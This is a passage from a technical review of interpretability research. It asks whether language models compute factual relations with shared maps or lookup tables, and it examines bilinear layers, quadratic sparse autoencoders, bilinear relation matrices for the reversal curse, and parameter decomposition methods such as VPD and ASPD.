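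A more basic problem for finding relations is that the eigendecomposition starts from one output direction, so it explains one answer across all questions. A relation operator requires fixing one input direction (the request) and keeping all outputs. The tensor already contains the necessary numbers when written in terms of latents, since fixing the latent for ask(language) leaves a table from attribute latents to answer latents. Pearce and colleagues do not report such a table for any relation. Such a table would also inherit the faults of the SAEs that supply its labels, including absorption. They acknowledge that output directions in a deep model have to come from SAEs and therefore depend on a dataset.

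### Most models are not bilinear

A three-index tensor describes a gated layer exactly only if the layer has no nonlinear activation σ. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) reports that gated layers with such an activation remain the default in deployed models. Their three weight matrices can still be stacked into a three-index tensor, but it no longer describes what the layer does to an input.

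The survey's conclusion that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch seems too strong. Pearce and colleagues started from TinyLlama, an ordinary model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removed the nonlinearity over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had kept its nonlinearity, and the gap was still shrinking. But the conversion changes the model, so an operator found in the converted model may not exist in the original.

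Using bilinear layers from the start makes training only slightly less efficient. In the small story models, those with the usual gated layer reached the same loss with 6 percent fewer passes through the data, but the two types performed almost equally when given the same training time. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that models with 500 million parameters needed about 4 percent more data when tensor versions replaced both the MLPs and the attention layers, and gives a personal estimate of between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better.

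Replacing attention matters for relations because attention heads often compute part of them. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes a layer that multiplies two linear attention patterns entry by entry instead of passing scores through softmax, so its output is a polynomial of degree five in the activations. A whole transformer built from such parts is a single tensor. It is too large to write out in full, but it factors into small tensors for the separate layers, from which one can compute properties of the whole. The same algebra would then cover both the step that copies "Peru" to the end of the sentence and the step that reads out its language.

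### Quadratic latents for ordinary models

A dictionary of quadratic features can be trained on an existing model's activations. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) gave each latent two directions, l and m, and the value (l · x)(m · x) for an activation x. Their decoder reconstructs the matrix x xᵀ, which contains all products xᵢxⱼ, instead of x. For a model the size of GPT-J, this matrix would have almost 17 million entries per activation. Training doesn't require constructing the matrix, because the loss depends only on the latents' values, the overlaps between latents, and the length of x.

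The aim was to find shapes that a single direction cannot describe. One group of latents, for instance, arranges the first digits of years in a circle. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, then compared three kinds of latent:

| Kind | Value on input x | In the toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | (w · x)², a single squared reading | Cannot isolate a pair of features: with w = a + r it gives 1 for either alone and 4 for both |
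| Composite | A weighted sum of a few squares from a shared pool | (a · x + r · x)² − (a · x − r · x)² is nonzero only if both are present |
| Quadratic | Any xᵀ Q x | Includes both of the above |

On the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, quadratic latents gave the lowest reconstruction error in every layer tested, followed by composite and then atomic ones. This order is expected, because quadratic latents include composite ones as special cases, and composite latents include atomic ones. Five directions captured most of a typical composite latent, whereas most of the unrestricted quadratic latents used nearly all available directions, which suggests that simple structure appears only if training enforces it.

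Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse activations. The individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50 percent, but the subspace that all the latents span agreed by more than 90 percent when the sparsity levels were similar. This is a problem for reading a relation from particular latents, since another run would divide the same space differently. However, a relation matrix is a sum of many terms, so it could stay the same even if those terms change, though no one has tested whether it does.

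More fundamentally, such latents may not show relations at all. Dooms and colleagues describe them as detecting patterns of co-occurrence, which is a fair description. In the toy example, x xᵀ for France and the language question pairs lang(French) with ask(language), but it also pairs id(France) with cont(Europe), and every other two features in the activation. We can infer from a pair that two features are present together, but not that a later layer multiplies them or what that layer writes as a result, because the autoencoder is trained only on individual activations, not on what the model computes from them.

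A pairing of lang(French) with ans(French) would look more like a relation. But it can appear only after the model has computed the answer, when one activation contains both. At that point id(France) is also paired with ans(French), so co-occurrence alone cannot distinguish the general map from the lookup table. The method also loses the overall sign, since x and −x have the same products. An atomic latent on the good–bad axis of the negation circuit would therefore respond equally to both ends. Dooms and colleagues have not tested how removing a latent changes the model's behaviour, and they name this test as the most promising next step.

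### Adding products to an ordinary dictionary

*PolySAE* keeps the encoder of a standard SAE and changes only the decoder:

x ≈ D z + Σ zᵢzⱼ Bᵢⱼ, plus a similar sum over triples

Each Bᵢⱼ is a vector that the decoder adds when latents i and j are both active. As with the cross term, when the latent for ask(language) is held fixed, the pair terms that involve it become a linear map from the other latents to the reconstruction. All pairs share a small number of components, typically 64, and the rank of any operator in this decoder is at most that number.

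The published examples concern word meanings. In GPT-2 small, the pair of latents for "star" and "coffee" corresponds to Starbucks. The strength of a pair term has almost no correlation with how often its two latents co-occur (0.06, against 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE latents), which suggests that pair terms do more than record co-occurrence. When GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs for how well the text matched the combined meaning, 12 percent scored above 0.9.

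The causal evidence does not test the pair terms directly. In the steering test, the experimenters added the two latents' ordinary decoder columns to GPT-2's activations, but not the pair term Bᵢⱼ. The intended word rose in the ranking for 230 of 324 combinations of prompt and concept. This shows that training with pair terms yields better single directions, but not what the pair terms themselves do. Like a bilinear autoencoder, PolySAE is also trained only to reconstruct activations, so its pair terms need not match the model's computation.

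*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) distinguishes "feature identity", which is what is present, from "feature integration", which is how features combine, as when "surprise" means one thing with "birthday" and another with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with a factorization machine, a model that predicts from single latents and from products of pairs. To keep the number of pairs manageable, the factorization machine gives each latent a list of 300 numbers and takes the products between these lists.

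Training the two parts jointly reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3 percent compared with the SAE alone. Products supplied the smaller part of this reduction. In an earlier version, where the second model only had to predict what a finished SAE had missed, the linear part supplied 95.5 percent of the correction. In a test of the joint model's effect on next-token predictions, the linear part removed 50.9 percent of the excess error, the products alone removed 8.6 percent, and both together removed 51.9 percent, so adding the products to the linear part gained about one percentage point.

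Claflin also ran an intervention, which is rare in this area. One of the 7,500 features in a second SAE, trained on the integration part, responded especially strongly to combinations of formal or casual and emotional or neutral text. Forcing this feature to different values changed the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that the two properties could not explain separately (p = 0.027). This result comes from a single feature, selected from thousands for its sensitivity, in one two-by-two design. Claflin could not say what the feature means. The texts that activated it and its neighbours most strongly ended in words like "that" or in a closing bracket.

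### Running a relation backwards

A bilinear form sᵀ M o can also score a proposed pair, as the query-key matrix did in the banana example. This matters for the reversal curse, the tendency of language models that have learned "A is the parent of B" to fail when asked for A from B. An operator o = W s can be reversed exactly only if W has an inverse, which is impossible when two subjects, such as France and Senegal, share an answer. The score works in both directions because sᵀ M o and oᵀ Mᵀ s are the same number, so the transpose of M represents the reverse relation without additional parameters.

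Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, looked for such matrices in transformers with 206 million parameters, trained only on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they withheld every statement of who someone's father or mother was. The withheld facts follow from the others, since a woman's husband is the father of her son.

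All 27 models memorised the training facts, but only some of those trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, were almost perfect on the withheld facts. The rest failed on them. Kim and colleagues then compared a successful model with a failed one, fitting one matrix M for each of the eight family relations on 125 families and testing it on 125 others. In the middle layers of the successful model, the matrices identified the right person more than 95 percent of the time, compared with a third for a guess that ignores the subject. In the failed model, accuracy was low in every layer. The successful model's matrices also followed the expected algebra. The transpose of the matrix for "husband" worked for "wife", and the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" worked for "father".

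This is unusually good evidence that a reusable map for relations exists, because the matrices work on families that weren't used to fit them (though the language model had seen those families) and combine in ways that nobody trained. When the team edited who a woman's husband was, the successful models also updated the facts that follow from it, such as who her children's father was. Across models, the accuracy of the matrices predicted how well these edits carried over to related facts, with an R² of 0.939.

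The comparison with other kinds of map is less convincing. Linear relational embeddings and translations scored around or below chance in the successful model, but the bilinear matrices were fitted to all true and false pairs among 1,250 people, while the linear maps came from Jacobians at only ten examples. A good bilinear fit also does not prove that a model computes with products. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that a bilinear probe reached 81.1 percent accuracy in a model that, according to the same paper, works by adding a single direction.

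Other work on the reversal curse points toward separate storage. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on facts in one direction fills one block of an attention layer's output-value matrix and leaves the block for the reverse direction at zero. The matrix does not require one block to be the transpose of the other. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that overcome the curse, such as hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. These methods worked only if training made the source entity a prediction target. The internal representations looked as though the model had stored "A to B" and "B to A" as two entries.

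The results are compatible. The family data included every fact for half of the families, so the models could learn from complete examples how relations fit together, and the penalty on large weights discouraged storing each fact as a separate entry. Coda-Forno and colleagues also used distances and linear probes, which could miss a shared matrix M. Together, the studies suggest that a transformer can learn a two-way relation but often relies on a table of separate entries instead.

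Kim and colleagues did not test pretrained models and doubt that all knowledge in them has one geometry. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) applied bilinear probes to three kinds of pretrained model, using relations between words rather than facts about entities. Words in one-way relations, such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of", occupied fairly distinct regions relative to the target word. The models encoded the logical properties of these relations only moderately well, and those of synonyms and antonyms less well, though a simple symmetric matrix would have been enough for the latter. Kim and colleagues suspect that the family matrices are in attention heads, whose scores already have the form sᵀ M o, but they have not yet intervened on any head to test this.

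## Can relations be found by decomposing the weights?

The matrices that Kim and colleagues fitted to family relations predict what their model has learned, but the model may never multiply by them. Transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms raise a similar doubt, because they approximate a layer with functions of a different form. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces. If a model actually multiplies by W_lang, the toy matrix that maps countries to languages, some group of these pieces should add up to it.

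### How the decomposition works

Every weight matrix W becomes a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads the direction v and writes the direction u, like a transcoder latent without its threshold. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition. W_lang already has this form, with one piece for French and one for Spanish. A relation operator would therefore be a group of pieces, whereas Elhelo and Geva had to look for relations in whole attention heads.

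Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues choose among them by asking which pieces the model needs on each input. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The model then runs with altered weights:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, with each mᵢ between gᵢ and 1

A piece with importance 1 stays on, while pieces with importance 0 and Δ can be on, off or anywhere in between. Training pushes the importances down but requires the model's predictions to stay the same for every permitted combination of masks m. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for those that change the predictions most. Two further penalties keep Δ small and discourage pieces that matter on many inputs, since such a piece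 may combine two unrelated functions.

It would be much easier to require only that the predictions survive when all the unimportant pieces are off together. But then someone could invent a separate piece to reproduce the model's output on each training text, and declare every other piece unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this would be a lookup table of the training data and would not explain how the model works. The stricter rule excludes it because pieces invented for other texts may also be on, and they would interfere with the output.

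### From toy networks to a language model

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes three versions of the method. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It was computationally demanding because each component was as large as the whole network, and it kept only the components with the highest estimated influence on each input. In June 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition introduced rank-one pieces, learned importances and random masks. Both papers dealt mainly with toy networks. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues added the search for damaging masks and the penalty on frequently used pieces. This version, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first to decompose a complete language model, a small one with four layers and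 67 million parameters.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 weight matrices (leaving out the embeddings). About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and 205 mattered on an average token. With only the important pieces on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. The requirement about damaging masks holds only loosely. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging mask, the KL divergence from the original predictions (zero if they are identical) was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because every unused piece adds a little noise to a layer's output, and a long enough search can always find a combination in which the noise adds up. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

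They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active elements, VPD damaged the model's predictions less under all three ways of counting elements. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer separately. When the transcoders were trained on the final output too, the best ones raised the model's loss by less than VPD did (0.23 against 0.42 in one comparison), but only in the setting they had been trained in. Switching a transcoder after training from clean inputs to inputs containing other transcoders' errors, or the reverse, made the damage 3 to 20 times as large. VPD's result hardly changed between settings. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors, which would make their latents poor evidence about the original MLP.

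### Feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, it tends to replace one broad latent with several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting, and it seems to be why Ameisen and colleagues found no single latent for "say during". It is especially harmful for relations because if a latent for "French-speaking" splits into one for France, one for Senegal and so on, a general map becomes a lookup table with a separate entry for each country.

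Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD should avoid this. Suppose a mechanism needs two pieces, but the decomposition splits it into many pieces in the same two-dimensional space, each aligned with one particular input. On any input, the pieces made for other inputs are supposedly unimportant, so the masks may turn them on. If they do, the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction.

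The results support the argument. As the number of available pieces varied from half to four times that of the main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count uses a different definition of "in use" from the 10,000 above.) In transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 latents, nearly all the latents were in use. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57 percent of the latents resembled more than one latent in the larger one, while 2.7 percent of the pieces in the smallest VPD run resembled more than one piece in the largest. The stable count is stronger evidence than this difference, because few pieces match closely between two VPD runs anyway.

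The toy example shows that this protection has a condition. Suppose the model's weights contain exactly W_lang, and the decomposition sees only the four training countries. Consider these six pieces:

ans(French) id(France)ᵀ, ans(French) id(Senegal)ᵀ, ans(Spanish) id(Spain)ᵀ, ans(Spanish) id(Mexico)ᵀ,
ans(French) (lang(French) − id(France) − id(Senegal))ᵀ,
ans(Spanish) (lang(Spanish) − id(Spain) − id(Mexico))ᵀ

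The six pieces add up to W_lang. Each of the four countries needs only its own piece from the first line, and the other five return zero for it, so they can be on or off in any combination. The decomposition therefore passes every test. It also has a lower penalty for frequently used pieces, because four pieces that each matter once add up to 4.0, while the two natural pieces of W_lang, which each matter twice, add up to 6.3. A researcher would conclude that the model stores a table. For Peru, however, the four table entries return zero, and the right answer comes from the last piece, which was unimportant on every earlier input.

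A decomposition can give each country its own piece of the weights only if each country has a direction that no other input activates. Under the same condition, a matrix can fit any set of answers. Ordinary text produces far more activations than the model's 768 dimensions can separate, so a piece meant only for France would also respond to many other inputs, and masking would reveal this. Decomposing on narrower data therefore gives weaker evidence about whether the model uses a map or a lookup table.

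### Decomposing a few facts

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The decomposition had 96 active pieces. Two pieces in the first MLP layer were important only at parts of Bryant's name, and one only at "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original weights made the correct sport much less likely and left unrelated examples largely unaffected. The effect for Bryant was greatest when they suppressed one direction for his first name and another for his last name. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed only the link from athlete to sport, as the work on the reversal curse would suggest.

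This looks like a table with an entry for each athlete, and Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where GPT-2 stores the facts. But decomposing two sentences would probably produce separate pieces for each athlete even if the model used a shared map. The two athletes also play different sports, so a shared map would need a different piece for each. A more informative test would be to suppress Bryant's pieces and see whether the model also stops associating Michael Jordan with basketball.

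Vigouroux and Sharkey note that, in general, activations from a few inputs span only a small part of activation space, and the pieces are arbitrary outside it. Their targeted decomposition therefore adds a second stream of general text. Sparse pieces must account for the target inputs without Δ, which is now a full-rank matrix that covers everything else the model does. On general text, Δ is always on, but training still penalizes any piece that matters there.

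They tested the method on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". The small relation here is from a software library to its usual abbreviation. On the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, targeting both prompts gave 77 pieces, and 69 of these closely matched pieces from decompositions that targeted one prompt alone. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas decomposition, and 32 both. The shared pieces can handle what the prompts have in common, including that an abbreviation comes next, while the other matched pieces contain what is specific to each library.

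The most convincing experiment used a larger model with 12 layers. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. They swapped the write directions within each pair, rescaled them, and left the read directions unchanged. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", even in the middle of ordinary code, while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The training does not optimise for this effect. The experiment is good causal evidence that a piece can link a particular subject to a particular answer, although they tried no other pairs.

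We would also expect this from a lookup table with two entries. Abbreviations such as "np" are mostly conventional, so there may be no shared attribute for a general map to use.

### Pairs of pieces in attention and MLP layers

Attention needs pairs of pieces, because a head compares a query with a key. If the pieces of the query matrix are uᵢvᵢᵀ and those of the key matrix are uⱼvⱼᵀ, the attention score is

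score = Σ (vᵢ · x_q)(uᵢ · uⱼ)(vⱼ · x_k), summed over all pairs i, j

apart from a rotation that makes the middle factor depend on the distance between the tokens. The toy head for languages needs only one pair: a query piece that reads ask(language) and a key piece that reads lang(French) + lang(Spanish). Kamath and colleagues split the score in a similar way, but their units were SAE features, whereas these come from the weights.

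Bushnaq and colleagues examined the second attention layer, which used only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces. One query piece responds to forms of "to be" and interacts strongly with two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". These pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", though they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Another pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing its contribution destroys that pattern in all of them. Every query and key piece in this layer spanned more than one head. Pieces that span heads would be useful for studying relations, which several heads often share, but the study's examples concern grammar and position rather than facts.

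In an MLP layer, the outputs of the pieces are added together at the neurons. In the toy layer that writes an answer only if the attribute and the request are both present, the first matrix could contain one piece that reads ask(language) and writes to the neurons for French and Spanish, and another that reads lang(French) and writes only to the neuron for French. Neither piece alone can push the French neuron over its threshold of 1.5. The linear pieces are therefore only part of the operator, which also needs the neuron's threshold to select the answer.

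Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure such meetings. For two pieces c and c′ of an MLP's first matrix, they calculate

I(c, c′) = (Σ |u_c| |u_c′| / Σ u_c²) × (Σ |a_c| |a_c′| / Σ a_c²)

The first pair of sums runs over neurons and measures how much the two pieces write to the same neurons. The second pair runs over tokens, and a is the strength of a piece's reading, counted only when the piece is important. In the toy layer, over the eight training questions, I is 1 from the French piece to the request piece and 0.25 in the other direction, because the request piece is also used for Spanish. I is 0 between the French and Spanish pieces. A relation marker would therefore show up as a piece that a whole family of attribute pieces depends on.

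In the real model, most values were far below 1. Many of the large ones occurred within clusters of related pieces or involved a few pieces that interacted with nearly everything. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this pattern, because circuits for unrelated tasks would interfere with each other if they interacted strongly. The second layer had many more interactions than the others, which they say may mean its decomposition is faulty. They call the measure crude because it does not show whether an interaction affects the model's output, and they did not use it to look for relations.

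### The princess and the lady

Bushnaq and colleagues' case study on the gender of a noun is their closest to an entity and its attribute. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. They found 150 pieces that matter for this prediction. The two strongest routes to "her" have roles similar to those of subject heads and relation heads in factual recall. On one route, pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the noun's female gender to "lost". Removing this route's final piece from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The other route starts from the verb and promotes pronouns.

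When the search was run without the damaging masks, only six pieces remained, and these gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The same six also produced "her" after "The lady lost", a prompt not used in the search. This is the closest the study comes to testing a group of pieces on a new entity.

This is weak evidence for a map from nouns to genders. The probability for the lady was also 0.895, so the six pieces may barely distinguish between nouns. "The lord lost" would have been a useful control. The six pieces also leave out most of the mechanism, because the probability of "her" after "The princess lost" fell below 0.0005 when damaging masks acted on the other pieces.

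A parallel search for "The prince lost" kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the princess's 150 at the same positions. The shared pieces included the route from the verb but not the route that carries femaleness. The six-piece version for the prince responded to both sexes and gave "his" even for the princess, which suggests that "his" is the default and the model needs information only to give a different answer. A relation with two answers, one of them a default, is a much easier case than languages or capitals.

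### Grouping the pieces, and finding them again

A relation operator would be a group of pieces, so someone has to decide which pieces belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues use a description-length criterion. If there are k groups, and group i matters on sᵢ tokens and contains rᵢ pieces, the cost of the grouping is

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify one group out of k, and α sets the penalty for large groups. Merging two groups that always matter together saves bits, because one name then identifies both. If they matter at different times, merging them means counting both whenever either is in use. One of the resulting groups contains pieces from two attention layers that all respond to opening angle brackets.

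This criterion is badly suited to relations. Each country in the toy example has one language, so the two pieces of W_lang never matter on the same question. The criterion therefore gives no basis for grouping them, and would be more likely to group the French piece with others that matter when a text is about France. It also counts only pieces that matter at the same token, so it misses a relation that begins at "Peru" and ends at "is". Grouping pieces by a shared partner, such as the piece that reads ask(language), would suit relations better. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used their clusters, because they could usually interpret the individual pieces.

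The pieces also change from one training run to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting points and matched each piece with its most similar counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained pieces. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output, were more consistent, scoring 0.81 for the per-layer type and 0.61 for the cross-layer type. When trained on the final output instead, they scored 0.44 and 0.35. The targeted decompositions of Vigouroux and Sharkey agreed well across two runs, especially in their read directions.

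The clusters agreed hardly better between runs than the single pieces did (0.32 against 0.28, comparing whole matrices). The variation in single pieces would matter less for relations if their sum stayed the same. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network has many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms. If so, a relation found in one run needs to reappear in others before we can treat it as a property of the model.

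### Using activation features to choose the pieces

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao and colleagues reduce this freedom by tying each piece to a feature. Their activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) learns one sparse code for a nearby activation r. Each entry of the code stands for a feature, as in an SAE, and also switches one weight piece on or off:

ŷ = Σ gᵢ uᵢ (vᵢ · x), with gᵢ = 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise

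Training optimizes the code to reconstruct r and ŷ to match W x, the weight matrix's output. VPD instead scores its pieces by the model's final predictions, so in a deep model the training signal has to pass through every later layer.

A transcoder is the special case where the gate reads the same direction as the piece and the code need not reconstruct r. Cao and colleagues therefore count transcoders as weight decompositions and include one in their comparison.

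They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. The intruder score is how often a language model picks the odd one out of five texts, four on which a piece is active and one on which a different piece is active. Guessing scores 0.20. Edit localisation is how much removing pieces from the weights changes the intended features relative to all others, measured with a separately trained SAE. A value of 1 is no better than removing random pieces.

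| Measure | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder score | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Intruder score | Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Intruder score | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Edit localisation, one target feature | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Edit localisation, one target feature | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Edit localisation, one target feature | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

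VPD's pieces were close to uninterpretable in the two larger models. Adding the local training signal to VPD helped only slightly, raising its intruder score on Qwen-3-8B to 0.24. Inadequate tuning could explain part of the gap, since Bushnaq and colleagues advise that several of VPD's settings need to be adjusted extensively for each new model. The transcoder, which isn't tied to features, did clearly worse than ASPD in three of the six comparisons, about as well in two and better in one. But it beat VPD in all six, so the tie to features explains only part of ASPD's improvement over VPD.

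ASPD does not require its pieces to add up to W, or the inactive ones to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements and left them out because they had mixed or harmful effects. But these requirements are supposed to prevent splitting. With tens of thousands of pieces and about 32 active per token, ASPD could give France and Senegal separate pieces, as an ordinary dictionary could. Each feature controls exactly one piece, so a feature for ask(language) could also switch on only one of the two terms of W_lang.

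For their case studies, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. One example comes fairly close to a relation. In the MLP of layer 7, features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox feed a piece that is active in contexts involving these names. This piece interacts strongly with a second one, which is active in news contexts generally and writes to features for news, papers and tabloids.

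The same route serves several organisations, so it is not a table with a separate entry for each. But its output is the same whatever the input, which makes it a single term of a relation such as "kind of organisation". A full operator would also have to map football clubs to sport and banks to finance for the same question. The evidence for the link is how strongly the pieces interact. For an attention circuit in the same model, by contrast, Cao and colleagues removed a pair of query and key pieces from the weights, and the expected attention pattern largely disappeared.

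### Testing a map on new entities

None of these four studies combines pieces into a map from entities to attributes and tests that map on entities left out of the search. The six pieces that worked for the lady come closest. Swapping "np" and "pd" is the clearest intervention, but it involves only the two libraries that the decomposition targeted.

The tools for a proper test exist. Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted a decomposition at all code written in CSS, a language for styling web pages, and ran the model with only the 1,638 resulting pieces. It still predicted CSS fairly well, but its predictions for other languages collapsed. This decomposition took about 7 percent of the computation needed for the full one. Someone could use the same method to target questions about the official languages of half the world's countries, then test the model on the other half with only the resulting pieces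 on. If the model uses a table, the entries for the other half would be in Δ, and the model would answer incorrectly. If it uses a shared map, the pieces for French and Spanish should also work for those countries.

If targeted decomposition found a relation, the result would be convincing, because the method is biased against finding one. It penalizes every piece that also matters on general text, so it favors a piece that works only for France over one that works for every French-speaking country. This bias would also make a failure hard to interpret, since the method might return a table even if the weights contain a map.
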